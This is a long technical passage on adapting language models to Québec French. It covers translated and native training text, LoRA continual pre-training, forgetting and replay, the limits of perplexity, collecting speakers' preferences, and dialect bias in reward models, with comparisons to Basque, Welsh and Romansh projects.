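Idahl and colleagues' results seem to favour translation. They translated about 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web text into 36 languages, then trained models of about 2 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of either these translations or native web text. On standard tests in Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translations matched the native-text models' final score after 28 billion tokens. By the end of training, they scored about 15% higher.

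The results in Norwegian show what those standard tests leave out.

| Test | Which training text gave better results |
|---|---|
| Standard tests in five languages | Translated |
| Norwegian versions of English common-sense and science tests | Translated, late in training |
| Completing Norwegian idioms | Native |
| Quizzes from Norway's public broadcaster | Native |

The native models led on idioms and quizzes throughout training, in both of Norway's official written standards.

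The 15% advantage may come from better source text rather than from translation. The English text had been filtered more strictly for quality than the native web text, and Idahl and colleagues say that this could explain the whole gain. They also trained each model only once, so some of the difference could be luck. The comparison is still useful for a developer working in a small language, because filtering the native text as strictly might leave almost nothing.

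When a language model compared the models' writing for fluency, those trained on translations did at least as well as those trained on native text. But human raters who didn't know which model was which preferred the ones trained on native text in five of six languages. This is weak evidence, because there were only 482 human judgments and about half were for Swedish, but it is a reason not to rely on an automatic judge of what sounds natural.

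Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, trained models on native Indonesian text, on Indonesian text translated from English, or on the translations followed by a smaller amount of native text. For every task except grammar, they then trained all the models on examples translated from English. The table gives the accuracy of their largest models, which had 774 million parameters.

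| Training text | Sentiment | Inference | Toxicity | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native (4.3 billion tokens) | 63.7 | 56.6 | 54.7 | 57.4 |
| Translated (2.9 billion) | 62.6 | 61.6 | 45.2 | 49.7 |
| Translated (2.9 billion), then native (1 billion) | 63.7 | 61.4 | 48.3 | 54.5 |

Translated text was good enough for judging whether a review is positive, and better than native text for judging whether one sentence follows from another. It was much worse for recognizing toxic comments, probably because what counts as an insult depends on the culture. The model trained only on translations could classify sentences, but it did no better than chance (50%) on Indonesian grammar.

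Adding native text at the end of training recovered some of the lost performance. In Tamil, the combination even beat the native model on both tasks tested, with half as much native text. These models are tiny by current standards, but training on translations first and native text last is a sensible approach for any community with a small amount of good text. Simplifying the English before translating it made the models worse at predicting native text, though it might be expected to reduce errors.

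Developers can also have a model write new text instead of translating existing text. This avoids copying English sentences, but someone still has to choose the subjects. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a corpus written entirely by models, and its developers acknowledge choosing topics to suit contributors to English-language Wikipedia. The *Marco-MoE* team instead started from regional and cultural themes and improved its models' scores on Indonesian, Turkish and other local-knowledge tests. Some of that gain may come from practice with multiple-choice questions, which the synthetic data included. Even so, a Québec developer who tries this should start with a list of Québec subjects, such as leases and construction holidays, and have Quebecers check the facts.

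### Translated instructions

Translation is hardest to avoid in instruction tuning, because few languages have large sets of requests and answers written by native speakers. Translated examples can affect a model's tone as well as its grammar and facts.

Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann (2026), in *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*, collected 600 sentences from English subtitles. For each sentence, they compared translations by OPUS-MT, a small translation program, GPT-5 and a Swedish speaker. When a character says of a house, "It's got good bones", OPUS-MT translated "bones" literally and lost the meaning. GPT-5 wrote that the house has good basic prerequisites, which is accurate but no longer an idiom. GPT-5 also translated "Why don't you go get some sleep?" word for word, which makes a caring suggestion sound like a demand for an explanation.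 About 40% of GPT-5's translations were as good as the human ones, and another 6% were better.

The team then measured which version each of 16 small models rated as more probable. Without the English sentence in the prompt, the models rated the human version above OPUS-MT's in 46% to 58% of cases. Adding the English lowered the range to 32% to 49%, so it shifted the models towards the literal wording. These low figures are more worrying because the sentences were ones OPUS-MT had got wrong. But the study's statement that *all* the models favoured the machine version is too strong, because without the English, seven of the 16 rated the human version higher slightly more often than not.

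Instruction tuning can strengthen this preference. A Llama model with extra training on Scandinavian text preferred the idiomatic version in 81% of clear-cut pairs from a book about English influence on Swedish, but its instruction-tuned version did so in 59%. Kunz blames translated instructions for such losses. However, tuning raised one EuroLLM model's score from 61% to 65%, and none of these comparisons separates the effect of translation from the other changes during tuning.

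The closest example from Québec is Chocolatine and French-Alpaca, the two French models tuned on machine-translated English. Beauchemin and colleagues say this training data is the likely cause of the models' low scores on Québec idioms. But this is a correlation, and translation itself may not be the cause. Lucie, which was tuned on text from France, also scored badly, and so did CroissantLLM, even though its training text included some Québec documents. Chocolatine-2 did much better on expressions from France, so tuning on translated instructions had not made it bad at French idioms in general.

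A simpler explanation is that none of these models were trained on enough Québec text. To test whether translation worsens the problem, a developer would have to tune three copies of one model, one on translated instructions, one on instructions written in France and one on instructions written in Québec, and keep everything else the same.

Some of what American instructions say is also correct for Quebecers. Telling someone to call 911 in an emergency is right in Montréal, though it would be wrong in Paris. But the same set of instructions may also give April 15 as the tax deadline, which is wrong in Quebec, and a model trained on the set learns from both.

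### Translated tests

Translated tests can hide the problems that translated training text causes. Kunz cites earlier work showing that translated tests tend to be easier than tests originally written in the target language, which makes models look better than they are. They also keep the original's subjects, so a French version of an American exam may have no questions about Québec.

Idahl and colleagues looked for the documents closest in content to the items in standard tests, and for most tests, more of these came from the translated corpus than from the native one. A model trained on translations from English therefore has an advantage on tests translated from English, which could explain part of that 15%. The tests also failed to detect bad translation. In Swedish, models trained on the output of three translation systems scored nearly the same, even though human raters had found clear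 differences in translation quality.

The Québec studies depend on translated tests too. Khan and colleagues used PAWS-X, a set of professionally translated sentence pairs, to check whether their models had kept their general French. This is reasonable because deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing doesn't require local knowledge. But PAWS-X would be a poor test for choosing between translated and native training text, because it leaves out most of what native text is good for. That comparison needs at least some questions written by people in the community.

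### When to translate

For each example, a developer can imagine that the user lives in Ohio and writes in English. If a good answer for her would still be good in Montréal once translated, a translated example is probably fine. If the facts, the expression or the tone would have to change, someone in Québec should write the example.

| Request | Where the training example should come from |
|---|---|
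| Fix a spreadsheet formula | Translation |
| Decide whether a report supports its conclusion | Translation |
| Explain how to file a tax return | Québec, because the rules differ |
| Explain "attache ta tuque avec de la broche" | Québec, because English has no such expression |
| Write to a colleague who has just lost her job | Québec, because a literal translation can sound cold |
| Decide whether a comment is insulting | Québec, because insults differ |

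The experiments support this division fairly well for inference, idioms, insults and local facts. The evidence on tone is more limited because it comes mostly from Swedish subtitles. None of the experiments tested Québec French.

Québec French also needs translation less than Basque does, because a model can learn to summarise a report or follow an argument from text originally written in French in France. Québec lacks local examples, and translating American ones won't produce them. Translating English documents *about* Québec might help, because they already contain the right institutions and dates, but Quebecers would still have to correct the wording. Nobody seems to have tested this.

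If a developer can afford only 1,000 examples written by Quebecers, those examples should be about leases, taxes, condolences and jokes, while translated examples can cover questions about spreadsheets.

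## Training a model further on the variety

The obvious way to use Québec text is *continual pre-training*, which means training an existing model further on raw text. The model is trained to predict the next token in Québec novels or forum posts, so nobody has to write questions and answers. The developer needs access to the model's weights, so the model has to be an open one.

### How LoRA works

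Ordinary training can change every weight, and it needs far more memory than running the model because the program keeps several extra numbers for each one. Two studies have trained models on Québec text, and both saved memory with *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA. A model stores most of its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and adds a correction, which is the product of two small trained matrices, B and A:

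new matrix = W + (α/r) × BA

The *rank*, r, is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. The developer also chooses α, which sets how strongly the correction counts. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, the numbers are:

- W has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 values, all frozen.
- B has 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 values, and A has 16 × 4,096 = 65,536.
- The program therefore trains 131,072 values, about 0.8% as many as W contains.

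BA has the same dimensions as W, so it can change all 16.8 million weights, but not independently. In a three-by-three example with a rank of 1, if B is the column (1, 2, 0) and A is the row (0.1, 0, 0.3), the rows of BA are (0.1, 0, 0.3), (0.2, 0, 0.6) and (0, 0, 0), which are all multiples of A. With a rank of 16, each row of BA is a weighted sum of the 16 rows of A.

This restriction can limit how much a model learns. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that models learned more from extra text on code and mathematics with full training, but kept more of their earlier abilities with LoRA. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025), LoRA training on Basque text alone barely improved a model's results on Basque tests. But *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) found that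 LoRA worked as well as full training for teaching a small Gemma model newer facts, once the rank was high enough.

LoRA seems a sensible choice for Québec French, since the model already knows most of the language. But neither Québec study compared it with full training or tried several ranks, so we don't know how much performance, if any, they lost by using it. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) points out that standard LoRA can still damage the model, because nothing in it stops the correction from interfering with what W already stores.

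### The first Québec models

In October 2025, Khan and colleagues released what they describe as the first open models adapted to Québec French. They trained three models on their whole corpus, using one or two older graphics processors, and tested them after three and six passes through the text. The table shows the average change in score after six passes.

| Model | Four Québec tests | Four general French tests |
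|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM (1.35 billion parameters) | +4.45 | +3.54 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +1.18 | −8.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.72 | +13.02 |

Khan and colleagues conclude that training a model on a regional variety can improve its performance on both varieties if the model is large enough to learn from the new text without losing what it had already learned. However, all three models got worse at Fr-BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. CroissantLLM lost 18.69 points, Llama-3.2-1B lost 11.08 and Llama-3.1-8B lost 2.03.

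The gains look much weaker when compared with random guessing. Nearly all of CroissantLLM's 4.45-point gain comes from QFrCoLA, where it has to label sentences as acceptable or not. Its score there rose from 27.33 to 46.22, but random guessing would score about 48. It got worse on both tests of Québec expressions. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 5.84 to 8.91 on the larger of those tests, QFrCoRE, but that is still below the score of about 10 expected from random guessing.

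Its 13-point gain in general French has the same answer-format problem. Before training, the model scored 34.37 on film reviews, about what it would score by labelling every review negative (34) or every review positive (32). After training, it scored 57.11. On paraphrases it rose from 34.10 to 49.81, where random guessing would score 50. The training may only have led the model to vary its answers. The study therefore shows that the method is affordable, but not that the models learned much Québec French.

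Khan and colleagues also suspected that their models had learned to accept the mistakes that QFrCoLA penalises, because about 40% of the training text was unedited writing full of them. They proposed training on formal text alone.

### Formal and informal text

Three members of the team tested further training in a controlled study, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, published in November 2026. They trained nine models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 30 million tokens each and ran every experiment three times. They scored the models by likelihood, so the models didn't have to write answers. Québec grammar scores never moved by more than 2 points, while results on idioms depended heavily on the training text.

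CroissantLLM changed the most. The team trained it on five mixtures, each with a different amount of old Québec literature.

| Training text for CroissantLLM | Literature (million tokens) | Score on Québec idioms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 27.5 |
| All formal | 8.8 | 35.7 |
| 75% formal | 6.6 | 33.9 |
| Half formal, half informal | 4.4 | 33.7 |
| 25% formal | 2.2 | 32.2 |
| All informal | 0 | 28.2 |

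To find out whether any benefit of formal text came from its newspapers, encyclopedia articles or books, the team removed one kind of text at a time from the full mixture and filled the space with the others. The full mixture scored 33.7. Removing the books lowered the score to 28.3, which erased most of the gain, while removing either the newspaper text or the forums and social media raised it by about a point.

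The amount of text mattered much less. Doubling the half-and-half mixture from 30 million to 60 million tokens barely changed the score, which was 33.8. The larger mixture contained as much literature as the all-formal one but scored about two points lower, so the extra informal text may have lowered the score.

Further training harmed most of the other models. Training only on informal text, in this case posts by Quebecers, lowered the scores of eight of the nine models on Québec idioms, by as much as 7.8 points for Qwen2.5-14B. But it raised the scores of all nine on idioms from France, by an average of 5 points.

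The study treats the opposite movements in the two tests' scores as proof that the models' knowledge changed, since both tests have the same format. That would be an odd result, and the style of the definitions might explain the movements instead. Likelihood scores depend partly on style, and a model just trained on millions of forum posts might predict one set of definitions more easily. Running both tests without the expressions would show whether it does.

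### Models that already know more

Further training on formal text raised CroissantLLM's score by 8.2 points. The other eight models gained about 0.4 points on average, and none gained more than 1.5. Scores fell for the two models that started highest, from 35.9 to 34.5 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 39.1 to 36.9 for Qwen2.5-14B.

The study's explanation is that stronger models had already learned much of what the corpus contains. That fits the order of the results, but CroissantLLM differs from the others in more than its low starting score, since it is the only one built specifically for French and English. The experiments that removed one genre at a time also used only CroissantLLM, so the evidence for old books comes from the model whose results differed most from the others.

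The settings may also have been too cautious for the larger models. All nine models used the same LoRA rank (32) and the same small learning rate, which limits how far each step moves the weights. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* acknowledges that its results may therefore underestimate what training could do for stronger models.

For someone choosing a model today, the comparison between models matters more than the gains from extra training. Qwen2.5-14B scored 39.1 without any extra training, higher than every model in the study that received it. A developer with enough memory to run Qwen2.5-14B would have got better results on Québec idioms by using it as is than by using any of the further-trained models.

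### Old books and living usage

Both the books and the test lean towards traditional vocabulary, so CroissantLLM may have learned only sayings that were already familiar in 1900, rather than how people in Québec talk today. The researchers didn't check which of the test's expressions appear in the books.

The model did learn something about Québec. The same formal text raised its score on idioms from France by only 2 points, so a general improvement at matching expressions to definitions can't explain the 8-point gain on Québec idioms. It is less clear whether the model learned expressions that people still use. One would expect "attache ta tuque avec de la broche" to appear more often on a recent Québec forum than in a novel from 1880, but the informal text raised CroissantLLM's score by just 0.7 points. Perhaps people rarely use such expressions in forum posts, or perhaps they use many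 that the dictionaries don't include.

A developer could find out by searching the training text for each of the 4,633 expressions and sorting them by whether they appear only in the books, only in recent text, in both or in neither. If nearly all the improvement is on expressions found only in the books, the model has mostly learned old idioms. The developer could then ask a few dozen Quebecers of different ages which expressions they know, to see how many of those idioms are still in use.

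Until someone does this, the scores are a poor reason to fill a training set with novels. Literature makes up 29% of the mixture that scored best. A model trained on that mixture might understand the way the Montréal woman's great-grandmother spoke but be no better at reading the woman's own messages. It might also use that older style when she asks it to draft a message. The study can't rule this out because it tested only understanding.

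### What the model loses

When a model learns from new text, it can lose earlier abilities, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. An average score can hide this loss. The table shows CroissantLLM before and after training on formal Québec text.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Québec idioms | 27.5 | 35.7 |
| Québec grammar | 89.2 | 89.9 |
| Film reviews | 50.4 | 56.6 |
| Paraphrases | 35.5 | 41.0 |
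| Sentiment in various texts | 25.4 | 25.5 |
| Reading comprehension (Fr-BoolQ) | 56.2 | 37.7 |

The average score on the four general French tests, from film reviews down, fell only from 41.9 to 40.2. A developer who looked only at this average would have missed the 18.5-point drop in reading comprehension.

Fr-BoolQ has only 178 questions, so chance alone could move a single score by about 7 points. The drop is too large for chance alone to explain, and it appeared in all three models in the first study. Even so, the model may not have lost its reading ability. Half of the answers are yes and half are no, so random guessing would score about 50, and answering "yes" every time would score 33.3. CroissantLLM therefore started only slightly above guessing and fell to 37.7, which is close to what it would score by giving the same answer nearly every time. Counting its "yes" answers would settle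 whether it did so.

#### Replay

The usual remedy is *replay*, which means mixing text similar to the model's original training data into the new text. The team replaced part of the half-and-half Québec mixture with standard French.

| Share of standard French | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.8 | 50.8 |
| 10% | 45.8 | 47.7 |
| 25% | 48.1 | 45.4 |
| 50% | 50.1 | 43.1 |

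Reading comprehension recovered by 9.3 points but stayed below its original 56.2, and the score on film reviews fell by 7.7. Idiom scores barely changed, even when half of the Québec text was removed. At the 25% level, a mixture of French and English worked as well as French alone, so including text like the model's earlier training data seems to have mattered more than including standard French in particular.

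Elhady and colleagues found a much clearer benefit in Basque. They trained Llama 2 7B on 4.7 billion tokens of Basque, with and without English text making up 20% of the total. To see what the model was losing, they gave it puzzles with examples but no instructions. In one, it saw three lines such as "85, 24, 63: 85" and had to work out that the answer is the largest number.

| Llama 2 7B | Basque perplexity | Basque tests | Number and letter puzzles |
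|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.64 | 27.43 | 44.67 |
| Basque and English | 3.35 | 34.14 | 43.43 |
| Basque only | 3.58 | 28.89 | 20.12 |

When the training data included no English, the model's score on the puzzles fell almost to zero within the first few training steps and only partly recovered. Judging by perplexity, the model learned Basque about as well as it did with English included, but it lost much of its ability to learn a task from examples, which the Basque tests also require. Including English for only the first 10% of training gave Basque results as good as including it throughout, because most of the damage happens at the start. Newer models may have less need for English in the training data. Leaving it out lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on the Basque tests by less than a point.

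The kind of text can matter too. Khan and colleagues attribute the losses on Fr-BoolQ partly to a corpus that contains no questions and answers. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), which adapted two much larger models to Southeast Asian languages, favoured question answering, reasoning and bilingual text over ordinary web pages to preserve such abilities. A Québec developer could similarly include questions and answers about leases and taxes.

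### Why lower perplexity misled

Developers often track training by measuring perplexity on held-out text. This takes little compute and needs no test questions, and perplexity usually falls, as it did in the first Québec study. That study's figure was especially weak evidence because, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, the evaluation text overlapped with the training text.

The controlled study measured perplexity on text kept separate from the training data, but still got a misleading result. When the team removed the books, CroissantLLM's perplexity on Québec French fell from 15.91 to 10.46, the best in the study, while its idiom score fell to 28.3, the worst of any version with a genre removed. The team's explanation is that removing the books made the prediction task easier. This suggests that the books were also removed from the text used to measure perplexity. If so, the two perplexity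 figures come from different texts, and developers shouldn't compare them.

Even on identical text, perplexity is a poor measure of how well a model knows idioms, because idioms make up so little of the text. Suppose 1% of the tokens depend on knowing a Québec expression, and a model typically gives those tokens a probability of 0.001 and all the others 0.1.

| What the model learns | Probability of idiom tokens | Probability of other tokens | Perplexity |
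|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.001 | 0.10 | 10.5 |
| All the Québec expressions | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10.0 |
| Slightly better prediction of everything else | 0.001 | 0.11 | 9.5 |

The model with the best perplexity learned no expressions. It could have achieved that score by learning how forum users punctuate their posts.

*BLOOM+1* (2022) found in experiments with Russian that lower perplexity did not necessarily mean better task performance. Developers can still use perplexity to detect training that has gone badly wrong, but it isn't a reliable way to choose between two sets of Québec text.

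### Larger gains in Basque

Continual pre-training has worked much better for Basque. Latxa is a family of open Basque models from HiTZ, a research centre at the University of the Basque Country. The original version, described in *Latxa* (2024), started from Llama 2. It beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and trailed GPT-4 Turbo on most tests, although the largest Latxa model beat GPT-4 Turbo on Basque language proficiency.

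The extra training still helps newer starting models. HiTZ's *Latxa Qwen3.5 4B* gives results for a recent small model that was also trained on Catalan and Galician.

| Basque tests | Qwen3.5-4B | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 tests | 58.71 | 71.39 |
| Questions about the Basque Country | 40.74 | 62.82 |
| Questions about the wider world | 65.05 | 73.54 |
| Grammatical sentence pairs | 71.00 | 91.61 |

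All 16 scores rose, and those on questions about the Basque Country rose far more than those on questions about the wider world. An older model, Qwen3-VL-4B, started lower and gained more, rising from 49.93 to 66.93. This resembles the Québec finding that weaker models benefit most, but here the stronger model also improved a great deal.

Better starting models don't fully explain the contrast. *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages* (2024) reports an average gain of 12.47 points from training Llama-3.1-8B on Basque, while the same model gained 1.72 on the Québec tests. The tests differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but there are good reasons to expect a gap. Basque projects have used billions of tokens, compared with tens of millions for Québec French. Basque is also unrelated to the languages that dominate the training data, so a model can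 improve across the whole language. For Québec French, most of what a model needs is ordinary French that it has already learned.

Training on a standard language can sometimes help with its dialects. Latxa's corpus comes mainly from newspapers, encyclopedias and blogs, presumably mostly in standard Basque. *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects* (2026) tested models on stories about everyday physical events, and a 70-billion-parameter Latxa beat the ordinary Llama on all three measures in Western Basque. In standard Basque, Llama was better at classifying the stories, by 84.83 to 81.46. More training on French from France would probably help less with Québec French, because models have already been trained on so much of it.

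All this takes sustained funding. EuroHPC JU's *Improving the linguistic proficiency of the public open LLM for Basque* records a six-month grant of 129,621 node hours on a Spanish supercomputer, starting in February 2026. HiTZ launched Latxa 3 that November. According to Berria's *Latxa 3*, it had more than 4,000 registered users, who held about 300 conversations a day and requested about 500 translations.

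Even so, Aranberri Monasterio (2026), in *Zertarako nahi dugu Latxa?*, cautions that Latxa does not match the best ChatGPT and Claude models on many tasks. She argues for building it anyway, partly so that Basque speakers don't always have to rely on Californian companies for a decent answer. A Québec model could offer the same kind of control, and appeal to people for that reason, even if it never ranked first on a test.

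### Training on conversations and translations

Another approach, used for Welsh and Romansh, is to train on tasks instead of raw text. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes adapting a 120-billion-parameter model with LoRA at rank 16. The Welsh material was about 46 million tokens, roughly half the size of the Québec corpus. It consisted of laws and parliamentary debates paired with their English versions, plus 20,000 machine-translated chats. Training took a little over nine hours on eight processors.

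The model's score rose from 56.00% to 61.25% on 400 Welsh knowledge questions and from 54% to 72% on 50 science questions. Those gains amount to 21 and 9 more correct answers, so luck could explain much of them. The questions are Welsh versions of English ones, and Drayson warns that the model may do worse in colloquial Welsh because the original Welsh texts were all formal.

Drayson's replay method is worth borrowing. It mixed some of the original training data into the new training, along with the unmodified model's answers to a range of prompts. The model's mathematics score held steady, at 94.01% after training compared with 93.56% before. A Québec developer could generate such answers with any open model, even one whose makers never released their training data.

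Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland, has several regional forms and a constructed standard, Rumantsch Grischun. *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor* (2026) reports that most speakers have at best a passive knowledge of the standard, so a model trained only on it would write in a form that few of them use. The study's translation model kept to whichever regional form it was asked for. Training for *Apertus* (2025), a Swiss open model, included exercises in identifying the regional form of a sentence.

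In a comparable exercise for French, the model would identify which of two sentences uses the Québec word for a jigsaw puzzle. This would teach the distinction directly, whereas a model trained on unlabelled text has to infer it. The developer would have to keep the words in the exercises out of the test.

### What to decide, in order

The cheapest step is to test the models one could use without further training, including larger ones. If a hospital can run one of the large open models that already score above 80% on Québec expressions, training a small model further is probably a waste of time. If it can only run a small model, testing that model first shows what training needs to fix, provided the test includes the kind of messages its patients write.

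The developer should then choose genres based on the failures. A model that fails on old proverbs needs different training text from one that fails on a text message about a missed appointment. Short trial runs with one genre removed are feasible at this scale, and the developer should run them on the model they plan to use, since CroissantLLM's results did not carry over to the other models.

It makes sense to include some replay from the start and to train a second copy on the same amount of standard French for comparison. Neither Québec study reports that comparison. Without it, a developer can't tell whether an improvement came from the Québec text or would have followed from any additional French.

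The report should then give each test separately, with the scores before and after training, the number of questions and the score expected from guessing. It should also cover writing. Naiara Perez, one of Latxa's researchers, argues in UEU's *Naiara Perez Miguel* that building a system isn't enough, because people need to know where it has improved and where it hasn't. A model that understands more idioms but answers "yes" to nearly every question might still be useful for sorting customer comments, but it shouldn't be used to tell the woman in Montréal whether her landlord can keep her deposit.

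## Collecting speakers' judgments and deciding who controls the result

Training on Québec text can teach a model more of the province's words, but forum posts don't show how a chatbot should answer a woman in Montréal who writes that she may lose her job tomorrow. Developers have to ask people who live there whether it should comfort her first or start with severance pay, and whether it should call her *tu* or *vous*. They can collect the answers in three forms.

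Speakers can write requests and good answers. *Aya Model* (2024) reports that Aya, a project of the Toronto company Cohere, gathered 204,000 such pairs in 65 languages. Speakers can also correct a model's answer. If a chatbot tells a tenant in Québec that her landlord may demand a month's deposit, someone there can replace that with the correct rule. The correction gives the developer both a good example to train on and a pair of answers in which the corrected one is better.

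The quickest way for speakers to give a judgment is to choose between answers. In an Icelandic project that OpenAI described when GPT-4 was new, volunteers chose among four answers to each prompt. Picking the best answer gives the developer three preference pairs, because the volunteer prefers that answer to each of the other three.

### How a choice changes the model

Written answers go into instruction tuning. Choices usually go first to a *reward model*, the separate program that learns to predict people's judgments and scores answers accordingly. The usual formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is

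P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of 1 predicts that 73% of people will choose A.

Suppose again that 95% of the raters live in France and the other 5% live in Québec. If 70% of the raters in France and 10% of those in Québec prefer *week-end* to *fin de semaine*, then 67% of all raters prefer *week-end*, and a reward model trained on their judgments scores it 0.71 higher than *fin de semaine*. A reward model trained only on the Québec raters' judgments would score it 2.20 lower.

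The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If training ran all the way to its mathematical optimum, the result would be

new odds = old odds × e^(difference in scores / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot used the two words equally often before and β is 0.1, a common value, the new odds are about 1,200 to 1 in favour of *week-end*. Real training usually stops well short of that. Still, a two-to-one preference among raters can make a word nearly disappear from a model's writing. Another method, *direct preference optimisation*, skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot on the pairs, but it rests on the same formula and has the same problem with a lopsided pool.

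### Recruiting and paying speakers

One of the largest open collections of preferences in French comes from compar:IA, a French government website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026, with about 89% of the data in French. Taking part is easy because nobody needs an account, but the site doesn't record where its users live. Some of the votes may well come from Québec, but researchers can't pick them out to learn what Québec speakers prefer.

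A Basque project collected more information about its participants. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) invited anyone who spoke Basque to compare models over 14 days, and about 1,680 people made 12,890 comparisons. Participants first had to register their education and level of Basque, so the team knows that the sample is skewed: most had at least a bachelor's degree and spoke the language natively or very well. compar:IA's sample is also skewed, because schools and universities use it widely, but Termignon and colleagues can't measure how much this affects the votes.

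A Québec project could ask participants for their region, age group and level of schooling, then look for the groups that are missing. Volunteers who hear about an AI project online are unlikely to include many retired fishermen from Gaspésie. Showing some of the same answer pairs to people in France would also help. If both groups choose the same answers, the preference is worth knowing but isn't specific to Québec.

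Payment affects who takes part and how carefully they work. compar:IA doesn't pay its participants, and Aya's contributors were volunteers. The Basque team offered prizes for activity, which brought in more people but also some who cared more about making many comparisons than about making them honestly. The team had to find and ban them, partly by hand. Paying a recruited group by the hour would probably avoid this and reach people who can't afford to volunteer, though none of these projects tried it. Showing a few pairs twice, with the answers swapped, is an easy way to detect people who aren't reading.

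### What speakers compare

The Basque participants answered two questions about each pair, one about content and one about language. If their choices conflicted, they also answered a third about overall quality. The table shows the resulting ratings, where higher is better.

| Model | Content | Language | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before Basque training | 766 | 783 | 722 |
| A Basque version of the same model | 1047 | 1038 | 1050 |
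| Basque model based on Llama 3.1 70B | 1127 | 1083 | 1141 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1150 | 1082 | 1153 |
| GPT-4o | 1183 | 1093 | 1188 |

On the scale that such rankings normally use, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The small Basque model would then beat the original in about 87% of comparisons. The larger one is level with the two commercial models on language, within the margin of error, but GPT-4o would beat it on content about 58% of the time. A single vote would have shown only that GPT-4o was ahead, and the team might have gone looking for better Basque when what the model lacked was knowledge or reasoning. (All of these models date from 2024.)

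Separate questions are even more important in Québec, because a model that is weak in Québec French still writes good French from somewhere else. For example, one answer might give the right rule about deposits but say *week-end*, while another gives the rule from France but says *fin de semaine*. Most people should choose the first, and a reward model trained on many such choices might learn to score answers with *week-end* higher. Asking which answer is more correct, and then which sounds more natural to someone from Québec, separates judgments of accuracy from judgments of language.

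Presentation also affects votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes from compar:IA, adding differences in layout, length and style to the Bradley–Terry formula to remove their effect from models' ratings. An answer's odds of winning were 11% higher if it had one standard deviation more bold text than its rival, and 16.8% higher if its vocabulary was more varied by the same measure. Neither effect is large in a single comparison, since 11% higher odds raise an even chance of winning to 52.6%. But models have consistent habits, so small advantages add up across votes. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, including gpt-oss-120b, which fell 48 places.

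The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily the right one, because bold text can make an answer easier to use. Zilinskas and colleagues found no clear sign that their adjusted rankings measured ability better, and they recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted versions. For Québec, the method is more useful than the ranking. A developer could count the Québec terms in each answer, add the difference in counts to the formula, and estimate its effect separately for voters in Québec and in France. This would show whether Quebecers favour local wording when the answers are equally long and well laid out, which nobody seems to have measured.

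### Keeping disagreement

Quebecers won't all choose the same answer. If 60% of them want a bank's chatbot to say *vous* and 40% want *tu*, preference training can push the chatbot towards always saying *vous*, in which case the 40% don't benefit from having taken part.

Part of that disagreement may come from differences the developer can record. For example, older people may prefer *vous*, or everyone may prefer it when the message is about a missed payment. The developer should therefore keep every vote, with the voter's group and the situation, instead of storing only the majority's choice. Ties are also worth keeping. Both compar:IA and the Basque project let people declare them, although Zilinskas and colleagues left them out of their analysis, as earlier studies of style had done.

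If people are still evenly split, it's better to leave those pairs out of the training data and let users choose. The votes show which choices belong in the settings.

### Reward models from elsewhere

A small team may not have enough votes to train its own reward model. It can download one for free, but that model was trained on other people's preferences and may undo the team's work.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They ran the test in mainstream American English, then again after programs had converted the prompts and answers to African American English (AAE). Every model picked the better answer less often in AAE. The drop averaged 4 percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. One prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. In mainstream English, a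 reward model scored the refusal higher, but in AAE it scored the answer that gave a PIN higher.

All 17 reward models also scored the mainstream version of an answer higher on average than the AAE version, even when the prompt was in AAE. Training a chatbot with such a reward model teaches it to answer AAE speakers in mainstream English. Many of those speakers want that in some situations, so the preference isn't always a fault. But the developer may never have decided on it, and it would work against a chatbot that is supposed to let speakers choose which variety it uses.

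The weak point of this evidence is the conversion programs, which apply fixed rules for grammar and spelling. In an earlier check, AAE speakers rated the naturalness of one program's output at only 3 out of 5, so the reward models may have given converted text lower scores because it was unnatural. Mire and colleagues also used pairs in which people had written both versions, mostly tweets and their translations. On these pairs, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no clear difference. But the tweets weren't answers to anything, and the reward models were built to score answers.

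A later study, *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), found a weaker and less consistent bias. Yang gave ten reward models the same correct answer to a problem worded in standard English or in AAE. Eight had a significant preference, but the effects were small. On average, the models favoured standard English for problems about algorithms and AAE for problems about planning.

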